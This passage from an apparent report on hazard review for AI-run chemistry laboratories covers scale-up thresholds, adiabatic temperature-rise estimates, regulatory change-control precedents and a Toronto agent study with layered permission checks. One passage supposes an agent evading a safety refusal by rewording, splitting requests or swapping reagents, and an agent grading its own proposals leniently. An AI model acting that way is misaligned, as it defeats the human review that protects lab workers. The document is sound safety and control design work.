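According to Stony Brook University's archived web page *Hazard Reviews & Safety Protocols*, the laboratory director should review a procedure whenever someone changes, substitutes or leaves out an ingredient, or changes the quantity of chemicals by 25% or more. The director should also review it after an equipment failure or an unexpected result. Omissions matter because an agent simplifying a recipe could remove an ingredient, such as a stabiliser, that may contribute nothing to the yield but still matter for safety.

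Wesleyan University's *When Not to Proceed without Reviewing Safety Procedures* has a very similar list, but it sets the quantity threshold at a 200% increase in volume. Literally, that means three times the original volume, although the writer may have meant twice. A laboratory that puts such a rule into software should write the threshold as a ratio.

The University of Illinois advises chemists to start hazardous reactions at a small scale, which it defines as less than one gram of starting material and 25 millilitres of solvent, and to increase the scale no more than threefold in each step. If any reagent or condition changes, they should return to a small scale. Stanford University's *Scale Up Safety* (2023) applies the threefold limit to all reactions and allows only the quantities and the equipment size to change between steps. Researchers need their supervisor's approval before they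 begin, and they repeat the risk assessment after each increase.

The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) devotes a chapter to change control. The society wrote the guide at the request of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board after the Texas Tech explosion. The chapter gives no numerical thresholds. It lists changes that researchers may fail to recognise, including:

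- a reactant with an additional functional group, meaning a reactive cluster of atoms
- a different extraction solvent
- a new waste stream
- older materials or a trace contaminant
- a new location or a change in humidity
- the loss of an experienced colleague

The society advises laboratories to set thresholds where they matter and to say who can authorise work beyond them. Regulations set some thresholds, and others depend on the expertise of the organisation and the research group. Several changes on the list would never appear in an agent's plan file.

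### Why the numbers differ

The numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. Stony Brook and Wesleyan use theirs to decide when someone must review the hazards again. The threefold limit at Illinois and Stanford is how far chemists may scale up before they observe another run. At Stanford, even a twofold increase calls for a new risk assessment, whereas a researcher at Wesleyan could read the rule as allowing 2.9 times the old amount without one.

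This does not explain the gap between Stony Brook's and Wesleyan's figures, since their lists are otherwise nearly the same. Neither university gives a reason for its figure, and neither Illinois nor Stanford explains why a step should be threefold rather than twofold or fivefold. These figures are probably all rules of thumb that seemed cautious and were easy to remember. A laboratory that copies one into an agent's software should treat it as a starting point.

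Larger vessels lose heat less easily, which gives some support for limiting the size of each scale-up step. Tripling the volume without changing the vessel's shape leaves about 31% less wall area per litre. If the larger vessel runs hotter, the chemist has a chance to notice before scaling up again. A single hundredfold increase would cut the area per litre by 78%, with no intermediate run to reveal the extra heat.

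Scaling up in small steps offers much less protection against explosives, which may detonate even if earlier runs gave no warning. The Texas Tech students could have gone from 300 milligrams of explosive to 10 grams in four steps, each within the threefold limit.

A limit on the absolute amount addresses this problem. Stanford describes one chemistry group that requires extra scrutiny, safety controls and the supervisor's approval for volumes above one litre. Its limits for hazardous materials are much lower, at 0.5 grams for those with a physical hazard rating of 3 and 0.1 grams for those with a rating of 4, the most dangerous. If the Texas Tech compound had a rating of 4, the batch would have been about a hundred times the limit. However, this approach depends on knowing the rating, and a compound that nobody has made before does not have one.

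The five accidents described earlier show that the quantity a laboratory chooses to measure also matters. Morton's 9% increase in batch size was below both universities' thresholds, and T2's one-third increase was above only Stony Brook's. The 12% increase in Synthron's order was below both, but the 45% increase in its first-stage monomer was above Stony Brook's. Only the increases at Texas Tech and Hawaii exceeded both thresholds on any measure.

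The Foundry's separate triggers for equipment size and containment would have applied to Morton's larger vessels and Hawaii's steel tank. This comparison is a little unfair to the universities, which wrote their rules for laboratories rather than plants. But it suggests that software should check the equipment, and every ingredient at every step, instead of only the total quantity.

### Many increases below the threshold

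The borohydride example in the previous section showed how repeated 20% increases can add up. A trigger set at 25% does not prevent this if software compares each run only with the previous one, because five such increases still multiply the amount by 2.49:

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.49

Software that measured changes from the reviewed baseline would stop the second increase, which brings the amount to 1.44 times the original. Wesleyan's threshold, if it means three times the original, would allow all five increases even when measured from the baseline, and would also allow a sixth, to 2.99 times.

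The baseline should change only after a completed hazard review, however many runs have succeeded. Stanford measures each scale-up from the previous run but requires a new assessment every time. Langerman's limits on heating also prevent drift because they set both a maximum step and a ceiling.

Small changes to different settings can also add up. Raising the temperature by 10 °C roughly doubles the reaction rate, by the usual rule of thumb, and raising the concentration of one reagent by 20% may increase the rate by another fifth. With both changes, the mixture would initially produce heat about 2.4 times as fast, although neither change looks large in the plan file. Software therefore needs to assess the complete new plan as well as each edited line.

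### Using the possible temperature rise

A percentage does not show whether a mixture could become dangerously hot. Chemists commonly judge a reaction's severity by its adiabatic temperature rise, according to IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*. This rise, calculated in the first section, is the heat of reaction times the concentration, divided by the heat capacity per litre.

Take a reaction that releases 150 kilojoules per mole in a mixture with a heat capacity of 1.8 kilojoules per litre per kelvin. (A rise of one kelvin is the same as a rise of one degree Celsius.)

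- At 1 mole per litre: 150 × 1 / 1.8 = 83 K
- At 2 moles per litre: 150 × 2 / 1.8 = 167 K

Starting from 25 °C, the first, weaker mixture could reach 108 °C and the second, stronger one 192 °C. The heat capacity in this example is close to that of two common solvents, dimethylformamide (DMF), which boils at 153 °C, and acetonitrile, which boils at 82 °C. In DMF, the weaker mixture would stay 45 °C below the boiling point, but the stronger one could boil. In acetonitrile, even the weaker mixture could boil. Boiling absorbs heat and so slows the temperature rise, but in a sealed vial the vapour would also increase the pressure.

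These figures show how a percentage rule can miss a hazardous change or flag a minor one. At 0.6 moles per litre in acetonitrile, the mixture could reach 75 °C, below the boiling point. A 20% increase to 0.72 moles per litre would allow it to reach 85 °C, above the boiling point, without passing Stony Brook's threshold. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 moles per litre is a 400% increase but adds only about 3 °C to the possible rise.

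A laboratory could therefore add a trigger for the highest temperature the mixture could reach. The software might stop a plan if that temperature came within, say, 20 °C of the solvent's boiling point or of the temperature at which anything in the mixture starts to decompose. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes the risk of explosion as high when the process temperature plus the adiabatic rise exceeds the decomposition temperature.

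The calculation is simple, but the units are easy to get wrong. A safety lecture from Masaryk University (2020) also gives a heat capacity of about 1.8 kilojoules for organic solvents, but per kilogram. A litre of toluene weighs about 0.87 kilograms, so the equivalent figure is 1.57 kilojoules per litre. An agent that mistook the per-kilogram figure for a per-litre one would underestimate the danger, calculating a temperature rise of 83 K at 1 mole per litre instead of 96 K.

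An inaccurate heat of reaction could cause a larger error. If an agent predicted 150 kilojoules per mole and the true value was 250, the rise at 1 mole per litre would be 139 K. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* warns that algorithms may suggest unsafe temperatures or concentrations, and that even Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common reaction that often seems mild at the bench, can release enough heat to run away at a large scale. The review recommends measuring the heat by calorimetry before scaling up. A laboratory agent should escalate if this measurement is missing, unless the quantity is so small that the reaction would be harmless even under a pessimistic estimate of its heat.

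### Small edits that change the chemistry

Heat calculations cover only expected reactions. The University of Minnesota's *Chemical Reaction Explosion* (2020) describes an accident during a Fischer esterification, a textbook reaction between an acid and an alcohol. The researcher used a new starting material that resembled earlier ones but had a functional group the laboratory had never tested. The materials were cheap and the process was familiar, so the researcher saw less need to start on a small scale. The mixture exploded and splashed the researcher with acidic solution. The university suspects that the product was unstable or reacted with leftover starting material.

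Illinois lists Fischer esterification among the "mundane" reactions that chemists may scale up by more than a factor of three in one step. That may be reasonable for starting materials they have already used. Illinois also tells chemists to return to a small scale when a reagent changes, and that rule would have applied to the Minnesota experiment. A program that sorted plans by reaction name would not have flagged the experiment as new.

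Five years earlier, the American Chemical Society had put this kind of change at the top of its list: the same synthesis with an additional functional group. It is also one of the easier triggers to automate, because chemistry software can list and compare the functional groups in the old and new molecules.

An earlier explosion at Minnesota involved a less visible change. Kemsley (2014), in *More details on the University of Minnesota explosion and response*, reports that a graduate student was making trimethylsilyl azide from 200 grams of sodium azide. The group had altered published methods, notably by using polyethylene glycol as the solvent, and had run the reaction at least ten times. According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangers of: Azide Reactions, Large Scale Reactions* (2021), the explosion burned the student, injured him with glass, temporarily damaged his hearing and wrecked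 the fume hood.

The university could not establish the exact cause, but it thinks a change of reagent may have introduced water, which would have formed explosive by-products. UC San Diego's *Trimethylsilyl Azide*, which reproduces Minnesota's preliminary findings, names hydrazoic acid as a likely by-product. Alternatively, the thick mixture may have overheated in places because it was hard to stir. Water can enter a reaction with another ingredient without appearing in the plan, so where water would be dangerous, an agent's request to change a reagent should state the new reagent's water content.

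Langerman suggests another kind of trigger for azides. Reactivity may increase substantially when a compound has more than one azide group for every four carbon atoms. Trimethylsilyl azide has one azide group and three carbon atoms, so this trigger would have required a review before the first run, whatever the solvent. A trigger based on dangerous structures can find a hazard that was already in the baseline. It would not have identified the hazard from water, so a laboratory needs both this trigger and the rules about changes.

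Even a small change to a procedure deserves attention when the material is dangerous enough. After the azide explosion, the university advised departments to consider setting upper limits for classes of reactive materials, above which procedures would need additional review. It also told researchers not to change the reactants in a high-hazard reaction without thorough discussion and their supervisor's approval.

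The size of an edit can also mislead when the catalyst changes, because a reaction may need only a little catalyst, yet that catalyst can determine how fast the whole mixture reacts. A threshold based only on quantity would give such a change little weight. Langerman describes a pilot plant in which a new catalyst produced much more heat than earlier, smaller runs had. The existing 400-litre reactor had too little cooling and venting, and a detonation destroyed the plant.

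### Sorting an agent's proposals

The table below applies these rules to ten changes a laboratory agent might propose. It is not a published standard. "Checklist" means someone who knows the reaction answers a fixed set of questions and sends the change for full review if any answer is unknown. "Full review" means qualified people study every step the change affects before the robot runs the plan.

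| Proposed change | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New lot of the same grade from the same supplier | None | It is a replacement in kind if it meets the written specification |
| Temperature inside the approved range | None | Reviewers have already studied it, provided the other conditions are also in range |
| Same reagent from another supplier | Checklist | Its water content, impurities or stabiliser may differ |
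| Batch up to three times larger, at the same concentration | Checklist | The possible temperature rise is the same, but the vessel loses heat more slowly; explosives need full review |
| Different base | Full review | Bases differ greatly in the heat and gas they produce and in what they attack |
| Lower-boiling solvent | Full review | The mixture may boil or build up pressure, and the solvent may react with another ingredient |
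| Doubled concentration | Full review | The possible temperature rise doubles |
| Changed order of addition | Full review | Unreacted material may build up and then react all at once |
| New reaction type or untested functional group | Full review | The old study does not cover the new products and side reactions |
| Changed quench or waste stream | Full review | Destroying leftovers can release more heat than the reaction, and wastes may react with each other |

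For a new lot, "none" means no new hazard review, but a small trial run may still be sensible. Illinois recommends doing one first because impurities can vary between lots as well as between manufacturers. A robot can do the trial in a single vial before it fills a plate.

A changed order of addition is easy to miss because the ingredients and amounts stay the same, so software that compared only those would find no difference. At a final concentration of 2 moles per litre, the reaction above could warm the mixture by 167 K. Suppose the robot adds the reagent slowly enough that no more than 10% of the total is ever waiting to react. If the cooling fails and the robot stops adding reagent, the remaining heat can warm the mixture by about 17 K. If the robot adds everything at once and the cooling fails, the temperature could rise by the full 167 K. Morton's switch from four portions to a single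 addition created this kind of danger.

The quench can be the most hazardous part of a procedure, so a review that covers only the main reaction can miss the greater danger. *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* (2025) reports an adiabatic temperature rise of about 82 K for a nitration and 197 K for its quench. The quenched mixture was also less stable. With no heat loss, it would reach its maximum decomposition rate in 24 hours from a starting temperature of about 38 °C, while the nitration mixture would have to start at about 96 °C.

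A waste stream can also become dangerous because of someone else's experiment. Mattox and colleagues give the example of two researchers sharing a solvent trap, where ammonium collected by one reacts unintentionally with hydrochloric acid collected by the other. A reviewer needs to know what is already in the shared trap. An agent that plans only its own reactions would not have that information unless the laboratory kept a common record.

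### Triggers that are too broad or too narrow

Most of the changes in the table need a full review, including many that an agent would make while looking for a better yield. A laboratory that treated each one as a separate request would spend much of its time waiting. The hydrogen safety website H2Tools has a broader rule, under which the operator, the supervisor and at least one outside expert review the safety plan after even minor changes. That may suit hydrogen experiments, where a larger release can overwhelm the ventilation, but it would be excessive for a screen of well-understood reactions in tiny volumes.

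Stony Brook reduces this burden by having laboratories define safe operating parameters, within which researchers can change solvents, concentrations, quantities and temperatures without another hazard review. It also has three levels of review, the lowest of which is a clearance check by an experienced person in the laboratory. Its strict rule about ingredients therefore applies mainly to changes that nobody has considered in advance.

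Broad triggers can weaken safety as well as slow research. Mattox and colleagues say researchers very commonly want to go beyond their original limits, so even well-chosen triggers will often stop work. A reviewer who has approved fifty harmless solvent changes will probably read the next request less carefully. None of these institutions has measured that effect, but the risk is a good reason to reserve full reviews for changes that could affect the hazards.

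Triggers that are too narrow are harder to notice than triggers that are too broad. People complain about unnecessary reviews, but a dangerous unreviewed change leaves no sign unless something goes wrong. A laboratory that adjusts its triggers only in response to complaints will therefore tend to make them too narrow.

To counter this, reviewers could examine a random sample of the changes that the software let through. If they found one that should have had a full review, they would tighten the rule and check similar changes. Even if none of sixty sampled changes had needed a full review, up to about 5% of all the changes let through could still have needed one.

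An unnecessary checklist may take a few minutes, but a missed incompatibility can permanently injure someone. It therefore makes sense to use broad triggers for new ingredients, explosives and anything without measured data, and to give an agent more freedom to change settings within limits that people have studied.

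## Can a range of changes be approved in advance, and who approves a step outside it?

A laboratory can review a range of conditions and materials once, at the start of a campaign, and then let an agent choose any plan within that range. An authorised person must approve any plan outside the range before it goes ahead. Regulators already accept similar arrangements for chemical batches, medicines and medical software. In November 2026 researchers in Toronto described an agent that ran a laboratory instrument within limits that a person had approved beforehand. The agent kept to the limits, but the laboratory had no proper way to change them when a researcher wanted to go beyond them.

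### Moving the work to the start of a campaign

Suppose an agent will plan 200 runs and a chemist needs 15 minutes to check each one. The checks take 50 hours, and the robot has to wait 200 times. If three people instead spend a day reviewing the whole range, the review takes about 24 working hours, and software can then compare each plan with the range almost instantly. These figures are illustrative, and the saving depends on the number of runs. Checking 20 runs individually would take five hours, which is less than the range review.

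Reviewing a range is harder than reviewing a single run because the reviewers have to consider the worst plan the range allows, as with the Molecular Foundry's borohydride limit. They may need measurements that a review of the first run would not. A mistake in the review also does more damage, because it affects every run in the range until somebody notices it.

### Ranges that regulators already accept

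OSHA's guidelines allow a generic process hazard analysis (PHA) for custom batch work, in which a plant makes a slightly different product for each order. The company may study one representative batch if the batches differ only by "small changes of monomer or other ingredient ratios" and it has documented the chemistry for the full range of ingredients and ratios. OSHA gives no figure for "small". It also accepts a generic PHA for gas plants of similar size if they process no sour gas, which contains poisonous hydrogen sulfide, and the study accounts for differences between the sites.

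Synthron's acrylic polymers were this kind of product. Its last batch would probably have failed both conditions, because the first stage contained 45% more monomer than usual and the company had never measured the heat of the reaction. A new ingredient also seems to fall outside a generic PHA, since OSHA mentions only ratios. A laboratory could therefore use a generic PHA for an agent that adjusts the amounts in one well-studied reaction, but not for one that swaps reagents.

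Drug regulators use a broader idea called a design space. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) was agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies. It defines a design space as the combination and interaction of materials and process settings that a manufacturer has shown to assure product quality. The manufacturer proposes the space, and the regulator assesses and approves it. Working within the approved space does not count as a change, but moving outside it does and normally starts a formal approval process.

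The guideline warns that several ranges tested one at a time do not add up to a design space. The acetonitrile reaction in the previous section shows why. It could warm its mixture by 83 °C at a concentration of one mole per litre. Suppose a laboratory wants the highest possible temperature to stay at least 20 °C below acetonitrile's boiling point of 82 °C, so that it never exceeds 62 °C. The laboratory first holds the concentration at 0.2 moles per litre and finds that it can start at up to 45 °C. It then holds the starting temperature at 25 °C and finds that it can use up to 0.44 moles per litre. An agent that combined the two maximums would use up the whole margin:

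- 45 + (0.2 × 83) = 62 °C
- 25 + (0.44 × 83) = 62 °C
- 45 + (0.44 × 83) = 82 °C

The laboratory could instead approve the formula, so that the permitted concentration falls as the starting temperature rises. Or it could approve two narrower ranges that are safe in every combination, such as up to 40 °C and up to 0.26 moles per litre. The European Medicines Agency illustrates both options with a tablet-making process and notes that a manufacturer may prefer the simpler ranges, although they allow less freedom. Software can apply either option, but people will find mistakes more easily in the simpler ranges.

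A design space does not automatically apply at a larger scale. The manufacturer has to justify using small-scale results for production and discuss the risks of scaling up. The manufacturer does not have to find the "edge of failure", the point at which the product no longer meets its quality requirements, which is reasonable for a medicine because a bad batch can be discarded. For a reaction that might run away, reviewers also need an estimate, from calorimetry or a cautious calculation, of how close the range comes to runaway conditions.

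A design space assures the quality of the product, not the safety of the people making it. A reactor could make excellent product every day and still explode if its cooling failed. Design spaces also suit well-understood processes, which research reactions seldom are.

The third precedent deals with AI directly. Manufacturers of AI-based medical devices, such as software that analyses X-rays, often want to retrain their models after approval. In the United States, a significant change normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress created an exception, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes consistent with the plan then need no further submission.

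According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, including the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

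FDA recommends that a plan cover only a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on new data of the same type, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The modifications must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a modification fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the modification. For devices that update themselves automatically, FDA suggests setting boundaries on the range of updates. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

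The law also limits gradual drift. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. According to FDA, a modified version can be used for comparison once the agency has cleared it in a later submission. The previous section's rule for moving a laboratory's reviewed baseline follows the same principle.

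FDA's plans cover changes to an AI system, whereas a chemistry agent proposes changes to reagents and reactions. A laboratory could use such plans most directly for updates to the model behind its agent, by agreeing in advance which tests each new version must pass. They are harder to apply to reagents because the manufacturer has to describe each modification beforehand, and nobody would have listed TEMPO, for example, in a plan for the Chan–Lam project.

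### Counting the combinations

An approved range for a chemistry agent may include lists of materials as well as numerical limits. Suppose a laboratory lists 10 substrates (the starting materials), 12 reagents, 8 solvents and 6 bases, and each mixture contains one of each:

- Possible mixtures: 10 × 12 × 8 × 6 = 5,760
- Possible pairs among the 36 materials: 36 × 35 / 2 = 630

At five minutes each, checking every mixture would take 480 hours and checking every pair about 53. Of the 630 pairs, 154 would never share a vial, such as two solvents, but they could still mix in a waste bottle. If the reviewers find that a reagent must not be mixed with a particular solvent, software can block all 60 mixtures that contain both. If the agent proposes a thirteenth reagent, the reviewers have 36 new pairs to check instead of 480 new mixtures.

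Checking chemicals in pairs cannot find a hazard that needs three components. Chloroform and acetone, for example, can mix without reacting violently, but a strong base can make them react violently with each other. The base acts as a catalyst, so the possible heat depends mainly on the amounts of chloroform and acetone. A good table of incompatible chemicals would warn against mixing chloroform with a strong base, but a reviewer who saw only that warning might allow a trace of base, thinking it could not release much heat.

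Checking all 2,736 groups of three that could share a vial in the example would take 228 hours at the same pace. A laboratory could prioritize groups that contain something likely to make the others react, such as a strong acid, a strong base or a metal catalyst. If two of the six bases are strong, they appear in 592 of the groups, which would take about 49 hours to check. Checking only these groups would still miss some hazards, so the laboratory should limit combinations that people have checked only in pairs to very small amounts.

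The count also leaves out amounts, temperatures and the order of addition. With five temperatures and four concentrations, the 5,760 mixtures become 115,200 plans. The reviewers cannot study each one, so they rely on calculations like the one for acetonitrile to identify the worst plans.

### The Toronto agent

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes an agent with access to an instrument that separates the components of a mixture and helps identify them by mass. The agent proposed an experiment to find the best oxidant for making a dye, with six oxidant systems at four amounts each and four control wells. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared all 28 wells by hand, each with a reaction volume of 0.2 millilitres. The agent did not run any syntheses, but it chose which wells to measure and in what order, and interpreted the results.

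Before the measurements began, the agent drafted a set of limits based on the researcher's requirements. The researcher approved them once:

- the objective
- the metric for comparing wells
- the measurement method
- the volume of each injection into the instrument
- the maximum number of injections
- the wells the agent could measure

The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent needed no further approval for measurements within the limits. Software checked each request in four stages before or just after it reached the instrument:

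1. The agent's own server checked the request against the emergency stop, the permission switch, the approved limits and the measurement method.
2. The records service confirmed that the sample existed and that the user had access to the project, then opened a record for the measurement.
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserved the instrument and checked its list of approved methods, its queue and its current state.
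4. After submission, software checked whether the measurement had failed to start.

The agent had no other route to the instrument. It also could not approve its own campaign, delete records or alter the log of its actions. During the campaign it made 465 calls to its software tools, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests:

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet given permission to act | 1 | An injection before a person had allowed it |
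| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for control |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | An endless loop of submissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending two injections on one well |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 runs waiting |

These refusals show that the checks worked on a real instrument. But none of them involved a forbidden well, an unapproved method or too many injections, so the agent never tried to go outside its approved range. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

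The agent's scientific work was good. It obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells, flagged the other two as probable failed transfers, and found that potassium permanganate gave by far the most dye. A separate analysis of the same data also ranked permanganate first.

The study's software checked whether the agent could use the instrument, but not whether an experiment was chemically dangerous. If the chemists had approved a hazardous mixture, none of the four stages would have caught it. The researchers did not use the emergency stop during the campaign, and they did not test a trigger for human review, which would pause the work under an undesirable condition until a person decided whether to continue. The study therefore supports advance approval of measurements, but does not show whether the same design would work for reactions.

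### A change with no procedure

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The campaign finished with 20 injections, within the original limit.

This did no harm, and extra measurements of samples that people have already made would rarely be dangerous. But although the laboratory could set limits and enforce them with software, it had no MOC procedure for changing a limit when a researcher had a good reason. The handwritten changes to Morton's batch sheet were similar.

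After the edit, the software would have enforced 30 injections as strictly as 20, because it only compared requests with the number in the record. If that number had been a maximum temperature or an amount of oxidant, a similar informal edit could have removed a safeguard while every later check still passed.

An amendment form for this case could be short, with the old limit, the new limit, the reason and the approver's name. The same researcher could reasonably have approved it in a minute. The software should accept a new limit only with a matching approval. It could attach a digital signature to each approved set of limits and stop the campaign if anyone has altered them without a new signature.

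Raising a limit can also change how an agent behaves within it. The Toronto team later replayed the saved measurements on a simulated instrument with different injection limits. Under tighter limits, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st. The team ran the 28-injection case only once, so this may have been chance. Still, reviewers of a wider chemical range should assume the agent may explore all of it, including parts it had no reason to use before.

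### The steps of a change request

A complete procedure for handling a request would have seven steps. Suppose the agent working with the 36 materials wants to try a thirteenth reagent in 24 wells.

1. Software compares the whole plan with the reviewed baseline. It finds the new reagent, and also a different quench that the agent did not mention.
2. Fixed rules, which people wrote beforehand, classify the change. A new reagent needs a full review, and so does anything that the rules do not recognise.
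3. The software holds this plan and any later plan that depends on its results. Plans inside the approved range continue.
4. Qualified people review the hazards. They check the 36 new pairs, the most worrying groups of three, the new quench and the waste, using the request form described earlier.
5. An authorised person approves this exact version, refuses it or asks for more information.
6. The laboratory updates the safety information and instructions and tells everyone whose work the change affects. If the approval is permanent, the new version becomes the reviewed baseline.
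7. If the approval is temporary, it expires after the 24 wells, and the software removes the reagent from the agent's list.

A laboratory should also keep the completed request where people can find it. OSHA recommends keeping copies of process changes accessible to operating staff and to the team that next updates the hazard analysis. The laboratory should keep refused requests accessible too, since another agent may later propose the same reagent.

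The second step determines how much scrutiny the change receives. Drug regulation offers a precedent. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12*, some changes to approved medicines need the regulator's approval first, while for others the company only has to notify the regulator. As a manufacturer learns more about its process and the risks, a change that needed approval can move to notification only. A laboratory could likewise move a type of solvent change from full review to a checklist after several reviews and measurements.

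### Who may classify and authorise a change

The agent should not classify its own proposal, partly because a quick approval helps it reach its goal. More importantly, the same gap in knowledge that made the proposal dangerous would probably make the classification wrong. An agent that did not know lithium aluminium hydride reacts violently with methanol would propose the swap and call it minor. The same applies to people. Synthron's superintendent saw a slightly larger order and would probably have classified the change as minor.

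FDA lets manufacturers judge for themselves whether a modification fits their approved plan, but they work from a short list of specific modifications, must document their decisions and may face legal action if they depart from the plan. An agent faces no such consequences, and it often proposes changes that aren't on any list. It can still help with classification by pointing out hazards. A sensible rule would let the agent move its proposal to a stricter category but never to a more lenient one.

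The authority to approve a change should depend on what could go wrong. The following arrangement is one possibility for a laboratory, not an existing standard:

| Proposal | Who reviews it | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan inside the approved range | Software confirms that it is inside | The person who approved the range has already done so |
| A familiar change that needs a checklist | Someone who knows the reaction | The chemist responsible for the reaction |
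| A new reagent or reaction type | A team that includes a safety specialist | A senior person who did not set the agent's goal |
| A wider approved range | A team as qualified as the original one | Someone with at least the authority of the original approver |
| A change to the classification rules or the checking software | A safety specialist and a software engineer | The person responsible for the laboratory's safety |

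A temporary change needs the same approver as a permanent one, because a reaction that runs only once can still explode. The approver can accept less evidence if the trial is very small, but should say so in the record. Each approver also needs a deputy, or somebody will be tempted to edit the record when an urgent request arrives while the approver is on holiday.

The last row of the table is there to stop the team running a campaign from editing the classification rules, which could reduce a full review to a checklist without any change to the plan. In a small laboratory, the same person may well run the campaign and look after safety, in which case someone from outside should approve changes to the rules.

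Letting the agent draft its own limits, as in Toronto, is convenient but needs care when the limits are chemical. A reviewer who sees a finished draft may check whether the proposed range seems reasonable without asking what it omits. Reviewers could write down their own limits before reading the agent's, as when updating a HAZOP study.

An agent may also try to work around a refusal. The Toronto agent's instructions described a refusal as information to use in correcting its next step, which is sensible when a queue is full. But after a refusal on safety grounds, an agent might reword the request, split it into smaller changes or choose a similar reagent. A check for identical calls would not catch these new requests. The software should link similar requests and show the reviewer the earlier refusals, and after two or three attempts a person should talk to whoever set the agent's goal.

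### What happens while a request waits

Only the affected work should stop. In the Toronto simulation, each measurement took 15 minutes. At that rate, an instrument left idle from six in the evening until a reviewer arrived at eight the next morning would miss 56 measurements. Such delays create pressure to approve requests hastily. The laboratory can reduce this pressure by keeping a list of useful work inside the approved range, such as repeating promising reactions, running controls or measuring finished samples. The agent can also combine related proposals, so that reviewers consider five new oxidants in one meeting.

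The Toronto agent did something similar on a small scale when the software blocked its first injection because the agent did not yet have permission. It posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher. A chemistry agent should escalate in the same way, stating what it wants to do, which fact or decision is missing and what it will do in the meantime. If nobody replies, the plan should stay on hold, however long the wait.

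A hold is easiest before the robot mixes anything. Once a reaction has started, stopping everything may be dangerous because the mixture may still need cooling and stirring. The Toronto emergency stop blocks new submissions but lets an injection already under way finish, which is fine for a measurement. For a reaction, the reviewers need to approve a stopping procedure along with the range. Under that procedure, the robot might stop adding reagent, keep cooling and stirring the mixture, and call a person before attempting a quench.

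The baseline may also change while a request waits. Suppose one team reviews the thirteenth reagent with the eight approved solvents, while another reviews a ninth solvent with the twelve approved reagents. If both approve, the agent can combine the new reagent with the new solvent, although nobody has examined that pair. To prevent this, the software should repeat the comparison just before each approval takes effect and send any new combinations back to the reviewers.

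## Can hazard review keep pace with an automated laboratory?

Software can check almost instantly whether a plan lies inside an approved range. It can also do part of a checklist review within minutes, mainly by finding missing facts or facts that contradict the plan. A full hazard study still takes hours or days because it depends on people and often on laboratory tests. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI reviewers. The best one took about two minutes per case, but it approved only 38% of the plans it should have approved and let through 9% of those it should have stopped.

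### Reading, measuring and deciding

A reviewer has to read and think through the plan, obtain any missing measurements, and decide whether the experiment can go ahead. AI has reduced the time needed for reading far more than the time needed to take measurements or make a decision.

In the Toronto project's simulated campaigns, which had limits of 8 to 24 measurements, the agent spent a total of 10 to 24 minutes reasoning, according to *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. At 15 minutes each, eight measurements needed two hours of instrument time. A faster model would have saved very little time, although reasoning could become the bottleneck with a much quicker instrument.

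Safety tests also have a minimum duration. Differential scanning calorimetry, a common screening test, heats a few milligrams of a material at a steady rate and records how much heat it absorbs or releases. A scan from 30 to 400 °C at 5 °C a minute takes over an hour:

(400 − 30) / 5 = 74 minutes

A better AI model cannot shorten the scan. Heating the sample faster would, but the temperature at which decomposition appears to begin usually rises with the heating rate, so a fast scan can make a material look safer than it is. At the slower rate, one instrument running around the clock could complete at most 19 scans a day, and fewer in practice because it has to cool down between samples.

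The scan also misses any heat released while someone is mixing the sample. A chemist can measure that heat by running the reaction in a calorimeter with a stirred vessel, which takes at least as long as the reaction. Tests for slow self-heating can take a day or more. A laboratory can run more tests at once by buying several instruments, but each test still takes as long.

These times matter only when the data are missing. If someone has already measured the same mixture under relevant conditions, the reviewer needs only to find the result and check that it applies.

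### How much work reaches people

A simple formula gives the daily workload for human reviewers:

hours of review per day = proposals per day × share that need review × hours per review

Suppose an agent proposes a new plan every 15 minutes, day and night. That makes 96 proposals a day. If 20% of them need a person's review and each review takes 45 minutes, the work comes to 14.4 hours a day:

96 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 14.4

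Reviewing the 134 requests from a seven-day week would take about 101 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. One person working 40 hours could finish 53 of them, so the queue would grow by 81 every week.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the laboratory approved a wider range in advance and only 5% of proposals fell outside it, the work would drop to 3.6 hours a day. If every request instead needed a small HAZOP study, at the consultant Jody Olsen's upper estimate of six person-hours, the work would rise to about 115 person-hours a day. Reducing the share of changes that need review helps only if the changes that no longer reach a person are safe.

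A laboratory with just enough reviewers for its average number of requests would still have long queues, because requests can arrive in bursts. An agent may send none all morning and then ten when a plate of results comes back.

The Chan–Lam and Google projects both ran well below this pace. A full day of review before each of the two Chan–Lam cycles would have added two days. Human review can keep up with projects like these, but it becomes a serious constraint when an agent rewrites its plan after every result.

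### A test of three AI reviewers

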